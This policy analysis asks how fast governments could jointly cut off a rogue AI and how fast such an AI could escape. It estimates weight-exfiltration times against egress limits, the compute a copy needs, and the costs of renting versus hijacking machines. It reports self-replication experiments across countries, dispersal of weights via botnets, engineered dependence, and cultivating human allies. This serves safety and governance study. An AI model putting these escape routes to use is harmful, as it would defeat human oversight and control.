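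Having few decision makers seems to matter less than one might expect. The 27 EU governments usually need more than a month to agree on a sanctions package, whereas the 32 IEA members needed a day. Under the earlier formula for independent decisions, 32 parties can finish within a day on average only if each takes at most about six hours. Six hours is plausible for approving a familiar measure, and many of the governments had probably decided before the meeting.

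The cost of taking part may explain the difference better. Releasing oil lowers prices for the country that does it, while an embargo raises them. The Federal Reserve could have cut its rate alone, as it did after the September 2001 attacks, before other central banks followed. Cutting rates jointly mainly added confidence. The oil release is a better guide to a cut-off, because a small country's barrels hardly change the world price unless others release theirs too. Any member could have kept its oil and still benefited from the lower price, yet all of them agreed to the release.

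Reversibility doesn't separate the fast cases from the slow ones either, since governments can lift sanctions whenever they like. It probably makes people more willing to act on weak evidence, though. A central bank that cuts rates too much in October can raise them in November.

None of the four cases used a default that takes effect unless someone objects, but the International Health Regulations use one. Their 2024 amendments took effect in September 2025 for every member that hadn't rejected them, so nobody had to collect about 190 signatures. Members still had ten months to object, whereas a cut-off would need a deadline of hours.

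If the deadline were six hours and no party objected, C would be six hours for any number of parties, compared with 5.9 days for the ten parties in the earlier model. But if each party can stop the plan, a default is little help against a party that wants more time, because that party can object. A default also doesn't help if a data-centre operator never reads the message and so never switches anything off.

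Automatic execution was by far the fastest, and it is the only feature that removes C. It requires a trigger that a machine can measure and everyone trusts, such as grid frequency, a single number that every operator on the same grid can read. Cloud providers have no comparable number for identifying a customer as a rogue AI, so somebody would still have to judge whether it is one.

The imaginary ten-day case leaves half a day for agreement. Load shedding and an order like Sliney's would both fit into that time. The central bankers took longer, even counting only from the call about the text, and the oil ministers probably did too.

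### Treaties in the drawer

Governments could prepare for a joint cut-off by drafting the agreement now and signing it when the emergency comes. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) propose such "off-the-shelf" agreements in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for Chatham House, a London policy institute. They argue that binding global rules on AI are close to impossible at present because the United States and China put national advantage first. A crisis could make agreement possible by weakening vetoes and forcing governments to decide quickly, but it would leave no time to negotiate from scratch.

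Wilkinson and colleagues set three conditions for such an agreement. Governments have to agree beforehand on its scope, main obligations and wording, and on roughly how they will enforce it. The text should be modular, so that governments can adopt the parts that suit the crisis. The agreement should rely on existing ways of enforcing rules where possible, because setting up new ones takes time. Some protocols might not need a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, already has crisis arrangements that could extend to financial shocks caused by AI.

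Their main example of a ready draft is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down HFCs, a group of gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. An American-led draft existed years before governments were ready to adopt it. They also point to the nuclear safety conventions that followed the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 and the banking rules that followed the financial crisis of 2007–08. They warn that COVID-19 led to few new rules of this kind, because countries disputed its origin, experts lost public trust and the WHO lacked enforcement power.

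Most of these rules, however, came after the damage. The nuclear conventions came too late for the people near Chernobyl, and the banking rules too late for the banks that had failed. Wilkinson and colleagues write that lasting rules usually follow a failure, and their paper is largely about what governments build afterwards. That is useful for dealing with a second rogue AI, but it does not show that a treaty prepared in advance would help to stop the first.

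Kigali is also a weak example of speed. No sudden crisis prompted the amendment, and governments left the draft unadopted for years until enough of them wanted it. Having a draft ready saves writing time but doesn't make people easier to persuade. If everyone is willing, as the test for delay alone assumes, writing the text may be most of the remaining work, and a draft would help a great deal. The sanctions the EU prepared before Russia's 2022 invasion are better evidence for this, since governments adopted the first package within two days of the trigger.

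### What a false alarm costs

When a system lets one person act within minutes, that person's mistakes can take effect just as fast. On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a missile warning to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones, partly because nobody had prepared a message for false alarms.

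A mistaken cut-off would do more damage than a mistaken text message, because hospitals, banks and shops use many of the same data centres, networks and power lines as AI companies. Wilkinson and colleagues report that some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution during the WannaCry attack of 2017, because central advice had not reached them early enough. Doctors there lost access to patient records, just as doctors did where the worm had stopped the computers. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 disrupted banks, hospitals and airlines around the world, which suggests how widely a mistaken cut-off could be felt.

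Even a correct decision can have unplanned side effects. When the British relays disconnected customers in 2019, they saved the grid, but many trains shut down because of the low frequency. Some could restart only after a technician arrived, so passengers waited for hours after the power was back.

Governments can also misuse the authority to act fast. In January 2011, during mass protests, the Egyptian government ordered the country's internet providers to disconnect, and most did so within hours, leaving Egypt largely offline for about five days. A government with the power to shut down data centres could use it against a newspaper or a foreign competitor by claiming to have detected a rogue AI. Wilkinson and colleagues want emergency powers that activate automatically under defined conditions, but they also want courts and strict transparency to limit those powers. A court can hardly review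 an order that has to take effect within the hour, so most of the review would have to happen afterwards.

### How reversibility changes the trade-off

Suppose a cut-off costs K whether or not the alarm is genuine, and prevents harm worth L if it is. If p is the probability that the alarm is genuine, the cut-off is worthwhile on average when

pL > K, or p > K/L

Suppose, with invented figures, that a group of data centres loses $10 million for every hour it is down, and that an uncontrolled AI would do $10 billion of damage. If experts need a day to check the alarm and everything then comes back on immediately, K is $240 million. The cut-off is worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 2.4% chance of being genuine. If recovery takes 30 days, K rises to $7.2 billion and the threshold to 72%. Responders who can undo a cut-off quickly can therefore act on much weaker evidence, and sooner, without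 waiting for attribution to finish.

But a threshold of 2.4% means accepting about 40 false alarms for every real one. After a few outages, operators would probably start to ignore the order or find a way around it. The formula also gives no sensible limit when L is enormous. If L includes human extinction, almost any suspicion justifies a shutdown, so anyone who wanted one for other reasons could justify it by raising a suspicion.

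Most measures are harder to reverse than they look. The FAA cleared US airspace within hours but began reopening it only two days later, in stages. On 14 September 2001, private planes could fly again only under instrument rules, with no-fly zones around New York and Washington, according to AIN (2007). A patient who misses emergency surgery because a hospital's computers are down may not recover, even if the computers are soon restarted. K should include such harm, however short the outage.

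A milder first step could keep K low. Network carriers might isolate a site for six hours but leave the power on, which would protect stored records and let local systems keep working. This would gain time but would not complete the cut-off.

An order could also expire after 24 hours unless the parties renew it, which would limit mistakes and abuse. But then the parties would have to agree every day, and if they were late even once, the machines would restart with the AI still on them.

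## How fast can an AI copy its weights and obtain computers?

Joint measures have taken from seconds to months to work. Whether people could cut off a rogue AI in time depends partly on how fast it could set up working copies on computers outside its developer's control. It would have to transfer its weights and obtain computers that can run them.

### How long the file takes to move

The first part is mostly arithmetic:

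transfer time = file size / bandwidth

Bandwidth is the amount of data a connection carries per second. Engineers measure it in bits but measure files in bytes, and a byte is eight bits. A 2-terabyte file is therefore 16,000 gigabits, and a connection that carries 10 gigabits per second moves it in about 27 minutes.

A leading model plausibly takes up 2 terabytes, and may take up more. Anthropic mentions "multi-terabyte model weights" in the *Sabotage Risk Report* on its model Claude Opus 4.6 (2026). A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Rounding each weight to one byte halves the file, usually with little loss of quality.

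| File | At 10 gigabits a second | At 1 gigabit a second | Under a limit of 100 gigabytes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119 gigabytes (a mid-sized model) | 1.6 minutes | 16 minutes | 29 hours |
| 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 4.4 hours | 20 days |
| 10 terabytes | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 100 days |

The times for the two connections are minimums, since they assume that nothing else uses the connection and that the transfer never fails.

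### Why developers limit outgoing data

Most company secrets, such as emails or source code, are in small files that a thief can take fairly quickly. Model weights are unusual in being both secret and enormous, so a developer can protect them by limiting how much data leaves its systems, without having to recognise what the data is. Anthropic announced preliminary limits of this kind when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It said a theft would show up as unusual traffic, which its security systems could then block. It expects the limits to become low enough that even an intruder deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights unnoticed. The announcement doesn't include a figure, so the 100 gigabytes a day in the table is only an example.

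The limit can't be lower than the traffic the company needs for its business. Suppose the company sends its customers a terabyte of text a day. An intruder who took over the entire connection could steal 2 terabytes in two days, but the customers would get no answers and somebody would surely notice. With a tenth of the connection, the theft would take 20 days. The company could lower the limit by compressing the text before sending it, because text compresses much better than weights do.

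If the copying takes minutes or a few hours, it will be finished before most companies could assemble the right people to respond. If it takes days or weeks, staff have time to notice and stop it. If it takes two years, the model will be obsolete before the last piece arrives. Making a 2-terabyte file take two years to copy would mean limiting outgoing data to less than 3 gigabytes a day, which a million customers would use up if each received a page or two of text. A company with many customers can therefore hope to slow the copying from hours to weeks, but probably not to years. An obsolete model might still do harm, though the defenders would have better models by then.

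The extra time is especially valuable because the developer can use it without coordinating with anyone else. In the earlier ten-day case, somebody noticed the AI on the sixth day. If the first copy takes 20 days to leave, the developer still has two weeks after that discovery to block it.

But once the whole file is on a server elsewhere, the developer's limit no longer helps, and the AI can copy the file as fast as that server's connection allows. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, and it makes no difference for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

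### What a copy needs to run

To run at a useful speed, a copied model needs AI chips with enough combined memory to hold all its weights, plus some room for the text it is working on. The H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes running Qwen3.5-122B, a 119-gigabyte open-weight model, on two H100s. A smaller relative, Qwen3.6-27B, fitted on a single A100, an older chip with the same amount of memory.

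A 2-terabyte model needs 25 H100s just to hold its weights. AI servers often contain eight chips, with 640 gigabytes of memory in total, so the model would need four servers (32 chips) with fast connections between them. Fewer chips are needed if each has more memory. Seven chips with 288 gigabytes each can hold the weights, so one server with eight of them would be barely enough.

Air and colleagues put the rent for two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour and for one A100 at $1 to $2. At those prices, the large model's 32 H100s cost roughly $1,900 to $3,100 a day, and the small model's single A100 costs $24 to $48. With $10,000, an AI could run one copy of the large model for three to five days, or one copy of the small model for at least 200 days.

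For the largest models, finding computers to run on is probably harder than moving the file. A rogue AI might get around this by spreading in a weaker form that far more machines could run. Air and colleagues suggest that it could train a small model to imitate it, or use somebody else's small model. They add that the best consumer graphics cards can run both of the smaller Qwen models that copied themselves in their tests.

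### Renting computers

An AI that pays for its computers looks like any other customer. According to Air and colleagues, METR in 2024 described agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate kind of threat, which it called rogue replication. In 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, a test of the skills involved. It has 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining the weights, obtaining money or computers, setting up a copy, and keeping the copy running out of human control. The institute ran the tasks in a sealed environment and simulated outside services where possible.

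The best of seven models scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine of the 20 when it faced only the hardest variants. This scoring is generous, because a model could pass a task by succeeding in just one of ten attempts. Outside a test, the failed attempts might have set off an alarm.

The models could navigate cloud providers' websites, rent machines of a suitable size and handle cryptocurrency. They also persuaded some simulated people to give them money. But they failed completely at a simple identity check like those banks use, because their forged documents were poor. The institute expected this obstacle to shrink as image generators improved. An AI could also find a person who passes the check for it, knowingly or not.

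The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that two models had success rates above 60% on 11 of the tests by that summer, up from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023. The newer models were good at obtaining computers and money, but worse at setting up copies and keeping access to them. The institute still thought them unlikely to succeed in the real world, where an AI would have to complete every step in sequence without anyone noticing. If each of four steps had a 60% chance of working, for example, all four would work only about 13% of the time. The institute also hadn't seen any model spontaneously try to copy itself.

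An AI's income would limit how fast it could spread by renting computers. Suppose each copy earns twice what its computers cost, and its clients pay once a week. Every copy can then pay for itself and one more, so the number of copies doubles every week. If each copy earns only 10% more than it costs, doubling takes about seven weeks. If copies earn less than they cost, they shut down one by one. These figures are invented, but they suggest that an AI funded by ordinary work would spread slowly enough for governments to hold several rounds of talks. An AI that stole money could rent computers far more quickly.

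In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic saw a substantial risk that an escaped copy of Opus 4.6 would shut down for lack of funds or because of technical errors, even if nobody was trying to stop it. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and the report is weak evidence about newer models.

A shortage of chips would also hinder the AI. A cloud provider may not have 32 connected H100s to spare at short notice, whatever the customer offers to pay. According to Anthropic's report, computing power for running models is an extremely valuable commodity, and many of the company's employees could notice if something else was using it.

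### Taking over other people's computers

An AI that hijacks computers avoids the identity checks and bills involved in renting them. In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the security lab Palisade Research tested whether a model could break into another machine and set up a working copy of itself there without human help. They believe they are the first to demonstrate the whole process.

In each of more than 1,000 runs, an agent (a model with tools that let it act on a computer) worked on one machine in an isolated network. A second machine ran a web application with a deliberate weakness. The researchers told the agent to get into the second machine and install a complete copy of a model there. They counted the run as a success if that copy answered requests.

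The Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models have no access to theirs, so they copied the 119-gigabyte Qwen model instead.

| Model | Release | Working copies, leaving out refusals | Working copies in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 |
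| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Not given | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Not given | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 |

The best-known result, 81% for Opus 4.6, therefore describes a large model installing a much smaller one. It also leaves out runs in which the model refused. Excluding refusals is reasonable for estimating what a rogue AI could do, since a rogue AI presumably wouldn't refuse, but GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time.

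Getting into the machine was often easier than producing a working copy. Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in every run it didn't refuse, but only 16% of those runs ended with a working copy. Three months later, Opus 4.6 gained control slightly less often but produced a working copy five times as often. Much of the progress was in the stages after gaining control, where the AI Security Institute had found models weak in 2025.

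The researchers also rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on the first. It set up a copy on the second machine, which set up another on the third, which set up another on the fourth. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports an average of about 50 minutes per successful hop, and that crossing a border was as easy as moving within a region. According to Palisade's researchers, shutting down such an AI would be a jurisdictional nightmare. EU governments took five days to agree on removing Russian banks from SWIFT. In that time, a single chain moving at the test's pace would make over 130 hops if it never failed or ran out of targets.

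An AI trying to copy itself from one computer to the next would fail quite often. In the isolated network, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of attempts at the first hop, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The researchers saved each successful copy and started the next round of attempts from there. Without those saved copies, the model would complete all three hops without a failed attempt only about once in a thousand tries.

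### How far the laboratory is from the internet

The experiment heavily favoured the agents. Every target had one simple weakness, and none had the firewalls and intrusion alarms that companies normally use. The researchers told the agent which machine to attack and made sure it had suitable chips and enough disk space. Nobody tried to stop the copying or remove a copy afterwards. The agents were also following instructions, so the results concern what models can do and are no evidence that they would want to do it.

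On the internet, an AI would first have to find poorly protected servers with the right chips. Air and colleagues think this is probably the main obstacle, but they did not test it. Only a small share of servers reachable from the internet have such chips, although that share is growing and capable models are getting smaller. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Claude models have gained unauthorized access to real computers during tests, but gaining access is only one of the steps in copying an AI to a new machine.

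Palisade also built a public simulator that uses the success rates and times from the experiment and assumes an unlimited supply of equally weak targets. The Decoder reports that Opus produces 13,000 copies within twelve hours in this simulator. The number therefore doubles about every 53 minutes, compared with every twelve hours in the invented example earlier. But each copy of the model that Opus installed needs about two H100s, so 13,000 copies would need about 26,000 H100s that are poorly protected and within reach. The researchers call the simulation an upper limit.

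A shortage of targets would hardly help humans cut off the AI in time. If only 1,000 suitable machines existed and early growth matched the earlier example, the AI would hold half of them after about nine hours.

Better defences would do more, because they lower the chance that an attempt succeeds. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports a similar experiment, in which a worm driven by a model on a single chip spread through an isolated virtual network. Individual attempts were fragile, but the worm had no central point that could fail, and its copies went on trying difficult targets until something worked. A low success rate therefore slows an AI without necessarily stopping it. If an attempt takes t hours and succeeds with probability p, one copy needs on average

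t / p

hours to produce another. With one-hour attempts, that is about five hours at a success rate of 19%, four days at 1%, and six weeks at 0.1%.

Each failed break-in also gives defenders a chance to notice. At a success rate of 1%, the AI fails 99 times on average before it succeeds once. If each failure has a 5% chance of alerting somebody, the chance that all 99 go unnoticed is about 0.6%. Good defences can thus both give humans more time to act and help them detect the break-ins sooner. But a failed break-in may not make anybody suspect an AI, since companies see them constantly.

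### Would anyone notice the traffic?

Outside experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*). Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence considered the study's experiment a series of fairly standard intrusion steps. He thought a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos currently needs too many resources to replicate itself.

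Air and colleagues agree that copying leaves visible signs, including large transfers and unusual activity on the chips. But they point out that companies working with AI move large models all the time. An accountant's office would have good reason to investigate a sudden transfer of 119 gigabytes, but a cloud provider that rents out AI chips may see many such transfers in a day. Unfortunately, the chips the AI needs are on networks like the cloud provider's.

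In the experiment, most copies of the weights came directly from the previous machine, but some agents downloaded them on their own initiative from Hugging Face, a site that hosts public models. Hugging Face might be able to slow this kind of spread by removing the file, although anyone who had already downloaded it could still pass it on.

Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up. Companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 Mandiant report that Air and colleagues cite. But most intruders try to stay hidden and don't occupy the victim's most expensive chips. The owner of a hijacked AI server would probably notice within days, or even hours, that their own work had slowed.

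| How the AI obtains computers | Time for one more copy | What slows it | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting, with money in hand | Minutes to hours, mostly moving the file | Identity checks, cost, shortage of chips | Cloud provider, payment company |
| Earning the rent first | One to seven weeks on the invented figures | Low income, slow payment | Clients, payment company |
| Taking over machines | 30 to 60 minutes in Palisade's laboratory, unknown on defended networks | Few suitable machines, security measures | The machine's owner |

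Of these options, a large model renting computers with money it already has looks the most dangerous. The machines are already suitable, nobody else is using them, and the provider expects customers to upload large files. Renting also leaves the clearest trail, since the provider has an account it can close.

### The fastest worm

Slammer, a worm that appeared on 25 January 2003, spread faster than any other software has so far. At first the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes the worm had infected at least 75,000 machines, more than 90% of those it could infect. That was too little time for a committee to meet, and hardly any engineers could have found out what was happening.

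Slammer owed much of its speed to its small size. It was 376 bytes long, about three sentences of text, and fitted into a single packet, the unit in which networks carry data. An infected machine could send packets without waiting for replies. A 2-terabyte file of model weights is about 5 billion times as large. A connection of 1 gigabit a second can carry more than 300,000 copies of Slammer in one second, but it needs 4.4 hours to carry one copy of the weights. For the number of copies of the model to double every 8.5 seconds, as Slammer's infections initially did, each copy would need a connection of almost 1,900 gigabits a second.

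Slammer also started running as soon as it arrived on any machine with the vulnerable database software. A copied model has to find enough free chips and load its weights into their memory before it can run. Even with perfect intrusion skills and an unlimited supply of machines, the number of copies of a 2-terabyte model could not double much faster than every half hour over 10-gigabit-per-second connections.

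An AI could still use a worm like Slammer. A tiny program might take over ordinary computers within minutes and then wait for instructions from a copy of the AI running elsewhere. Those computers could send spam or attack websites, but they couldn't run a large model. If responders shut down every running copy, the botnet would have no operator. However, the hijacked computers could store the weights in pieces. Two terabytes split among 2,000 home computers is only 1 gigabyte each.

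## How long before an AI could no longer be cut off?

If a rogue AI's weights are split across 2,000 home computers and no copy is running, it does no harm for now, but somebody or something could restart it. Whether it has been stopped depends on what counts as stopping it. People may have only hours to cut it off if they have to erase every copy, but they may have years if they only have to keep it too weak to do serious harm.

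Four kinds of change could make it impossible to cut off a rogue AI. The times in the table are rough judgements, since nobody has yet seen a rogue AI go through any of them.

| What closes the window | How long it might take | What a cut-off could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Copies hidden in many places | Hours to weeks for a small model, perhaps never for one that needs a data centre | Weaken the AI, but probably not erase it |
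| Essential services that rely on the AI | Probably years, perhaps less in a single industry | Stop the AI, at a rising cost |
| Money, human allies or a government's protection | Minutes for a theft, probably months or years for loyal supporters | Stop the AI, with more resistance |
| Physical self-sufficiency | Probably a decade or more at today's building speeds | Nothing, since people have no support left to withdraw |

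### Copies in too many places

The more copies there are, the less likely responders are to find them all. Suppose they have a 99% chance of finding any given copy, independently of the others. They would find all of 10 copies about 90% of the time, all of 100 copies about 37% of the time, and all of 1,000 copies about once in 23,000 attempts. If they miss one copy and the number doubles every 12 hours, as in the earlier example, there will be about 1,000 again in five days.

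The shortest time before a small model could no longer be cut off is probably a matter of hours, because the laboratory copies that took under an hour had easy targets. A model that needs 32 connected AI chips has far fewer places where it could run undetected, and it may never reach 1,000 of them.

Once responders can't find the copies, they need something that works on machines they haven't identified. Vermeer's study for RAND describes three last resorts for this situation, the first of which is nuclear explosions in space. He calculates that it would take about 150 explosions to cover just a tenth of the world's land with a strong electromagnetic pulse, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, so large data centres might be among the better-protected targets. The explosions would also destroy the responders'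 own power grids, and an AI with backups or shielded robots might recover before they did.

The second option is to shut down the internet, and Vermeer considers three ways of doing so:

- The largest carriers could all withdraw their routes, the announcements that tell other networks where to send data. Nearly the whole internet would become unreachable, but most of these carriers are probably outside the United States.
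- The 12 organisations that run the root servers of the internet's naming system could switch them off. Nine of them are American, which makes this more practical. After about a day most lookups of website names would fail, but a capable AI could use numerical addresses instead.
- Engineers could physically disconnect the buildings where networks meet and the landing points of submarine cables. There are more than 1,000 such buildings and 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some would always find another way.

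These would slow the AI's spread but erase no copies, and people would then have to organise the search for the remaining copies without the internet. In the earlier model, a shutdown might lengthen W, but it would also lengthen C.

The third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Some would copy themselves onto the machines it runs on and use up the computing power, and others would hunt for the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the other two options, but he calls it highly speculative, and people might lose control of these programs too. Overall, he finds that existing tools may not be effective against an AI that has spread worldwide. He left out more local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he thinks would probably be better than a pulse where responders know their targets.

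### What could the surviving copies do?

The computers a surviving copy can use limit how dangerous it is. Vermeer points out that a rogue AI might have to gather computing power from scattered devices and get past their defences, whereas people could give their own AI whole data centres. If people kept control of the large data centres, the rogue AI would have to work through a smaller model.

Small models can still do harm. In Palisade's test, a model running on a single chip copied itself through four countries. Small models are also getting better. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), efficiency gains at today's pace could expand a fully automated research workforce a hundredfold in months or years. If such gains reached the hidden copies, the copies could do much more with the same hardware. People would have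 the same gains and far more chips, so they would probably stay ahead overall. That lead would help in a contest of cyberattack and defence, but it would help less if the AI needed to succeed only once, for example at designing a pathogen.

Somebody could restart a stored copy of a dispersed AI years later, so containing the AI would mean checking who runs what on large clusters for as long as a copy might exist. That would be a lot of work, but much less than searching every computer in the world. Dispersal therefore makes a complete cut-off close to impossible, but a partial one could remain useful for a long time.

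### When essential services depend on the AI

People may become unable to switch off an AI because they depend on it. If it schedules a country's trains, balances its power grid and manages its hospital records, cutting it off would hurt the people the cut-off is supposed to protect.

In the earlier false-alarm example, a 30-day cut-off costing $10 million an hour was worthwhile only if the alarm had more than a 72% chance of being genuine. If reliance on the AI raised the cost to $14 million an hour, the cut-off would cost more than the $10 billion in damage it would prevent, even if the alarm were certain to be genuine. This limit on cost would not apply if the AI threatened human extinction, but officials might not believe the threat until it was too late.

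An AI could also build this reliance on purpose. In a discussion attached to *Superintelligence 6*, reading-group notes on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, one participant imagines a stock-trading AI that arranges its investments so that stopping it would ruin many powerful financial firms. The firms make money as long as it keeps running, and the potential losses grow as it takes over more of the economy. The participant adds that the AI wouldn't need to be exceptionally intelligent to do this.

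Some organisations have come to rely on AI very quickly. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the share of its approved code that AI writes, which rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. But these are the company's own figures, and few other organisations are likely to adopt AI as eagerly as an AI company. Anthropic could also go back to writing code by hand, which would slow its work but wouldn't interrupt an essential service such as electricity.

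Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect most of society to move much more slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish what AI can do from how fast people adopt it. Organisations have to change their habits, rules and equipment before they benefit from a new technology, and they are especially cautious where mistakes can kill. Factories took about four decades to benefit fully from electricity, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. If AI spreads at a similar pace, institutions will have years to notice and limit a dangerous dependence on it.

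This is a good reason to expect reliance to grow slowly in power stations and hospitals. But slow adoption wouldn't delay the dispersal of a rogue AI that spreads by breaking into computers. Reliance could also become dangerous in one industry long before it was widespread, for example if most banks used the same model to approve payments.

Even heavy reliance on AI need not be permanent. When hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, grid staff drove to the substations and operated the switches by hand. Most customers had electricity again within about six hours. This was possible because the switches still worked manually and the staff still knew how to use them. A country that had dismissed such staff ten years earlier would suffer much more from cutting off a rogue AI.

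### Money, allies and protectors

Money is probably the quickest form of entrenchment to get. On 21 February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in a single theft, which the FBI blamed on North Korea. At the rents in the previous section, that sum would keep between 1,300 and 2,200 copies of a 2-terabyte model running for a year. But a thief can't spend that much freely, because investigators trace stolen cryptocurrency through public records and exchanges freeze what they recognise. Cloud providers might also not have enough chips to rent out. Money would therefore make a cut-off harder, but payment companies could take some of it away, especially if they acted together.

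Winning allies would take an AI longer, although people can grow attached to an AI that isn't trying to win them over. OpenAI released a model called GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced a successor. Many users protested, some calling the model a friend, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, so the protests delayed the shutdown of an ordinary commercial product by about six months. Many users would presumably have given the model up sooner if anyone had claimed it was a danger to the public. But an AI that wanted defenders could choose to befriend people who would be more useful to it than customers, such as engineers at data centres.

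A government would be the most powerful protector a rogue AI could have. Chan and colleagues warn that rapid AI progress could allow a state to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. A leader who believed this might shelter a rogue AI in exchange for its help, or refuse to shut it down in case a rival kept its own copy. One person might be able to make such a deal in an afternoon, though there is no good evidence on how long it would take.

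People could still cut off the AI afterwards, because it would depend on the country for electricity and chips. They would first have to change the government's mind, block its supplies or use force. By the earlier definitions, this is a refusal, not a delay.

### When the AI no longer needs people

Once an AI was physically self-sufficient, people could stop it only by attacking its machines.

Building the necessary industry takes people years. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC started work on its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and began mass production there in late 2024. A new reactor at the Vogtle nuclear power station in Georgia took ten years, from 2013 to 2023. Data centres can be built much faster. Elon Musk's company xAI says it set one up in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, using an empty factory and 100,000 chips that others had already made.

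Such projects also have to wait for permits, investors and court cases, which an AI might ignore. But TSMC needed more than three years even with decades of experience and hundreds of suppliers. Chan and colleagues also say hardware progress depends on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years, which is one reason they expect software to speed up first.

An AI could use the world's existing chip plants and power stations, but it would need machines to replace the people who work in them, and those machines are scarce. Factories around the world installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body. Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people keep today's AI running. At the 2024 rate, making 20 million robots would take 37 years. If production doubled every year, it would take a little over five.

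Both figures are crude. A robot can work nights and might replace several people, but most of today's industrial robots are arms bolted to a factory floor that can't climb a pylon or find a leaking pipe. Yearly doubling would also be far faster than today's growth. It might become possible if robots did most of the work of building more robots and factories, a feedback loop that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls an industrial explosion.

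*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. This 69-year gap is only weak evidence that self-sufficiency is far off, because an AI could maintain its own hardware without automating every job. The forecasts are also unstable. The previous survey's date for full automation was 2164, and the wording of the question alone can move an answer by 10 to 15 years. The paper adds that some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI within one to four years.

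The AI would not have to replace everything at once. If installed chips last five to seven years, as AI Impacts estimates, and a new chip plant takes about four years to build, the AI could run on existing chips while it built the plant. But it would need electricity and repairs from the first day. People who controlled the power stations could still stop it during those years, so it would first need robots to keep the power on.

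### If the AI improves while people are still talking

All these estimates assume that the AI's abilities stay much the same. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that what governments could do would depend on the speed of the "takeoff", the passage from human-level AI to AI far more capable than all of humanity:

- In a fast takeoff, which takes minutes to days, people could do little beyond what they had prepared beforehand.
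- In a moderate takeoff, over months or years, they could use existing institutions but would have no time to build new ones.
- In a slow takeoff, over decades or longer, they could negotiate treaties and try out different policies.

W and the length of the takeoff are different, but a fast takeoff could shorten all the times in the table, because a more capable AI would probably be better at hiding, earning money and designing robots.

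Bostrom expected a fast or moderate takeoff. He reasoned that

rate of improvement = effort applied / difficulty of improving

and that the effort would rise steeply once an AI did most of the work of improving itself. The difficulty might meanwhile stay the same or even fall. The author of *Superintelligence 6* doubts that an AI project would reach that point easily, and gives Google as an example. If Google made its search engine 10% faster to use and its staff spent 0.5% of their working time searching, the improvement would save only 0.05% of their time. Google's next improvement would therefore arrive hardly any sooner. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects more bluntly that science and engineering simply don't move from below human level to far above it in days or hours.

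The Google example looks less reassuring in 2026, because AI now does much more than save its developers a few minutes a day. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, consider what would happen if AI did all the research needed to improve AI software. Progress would then depend on r, which measures whether research effort grows fast enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and gradually fades if r is below 1.

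Estimates from three areas of AI research put r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be improving ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation. It would then improve as much in five weeks as it does in a year today, and would make about ten months' worth of progress during 30 days of talks.

Other obstacles may well hinder this acceleration. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their data are limited, that experiments might need ever more computing power and that a large training run can take three months or longer. These limits would be especially severe for an escaped AI, which would have few chips to experiment with on hijacked machines. The acceleration would take place in the data centres of a large AI company, and if the improving AI was still there, the company could switch it off without asking anyone else.

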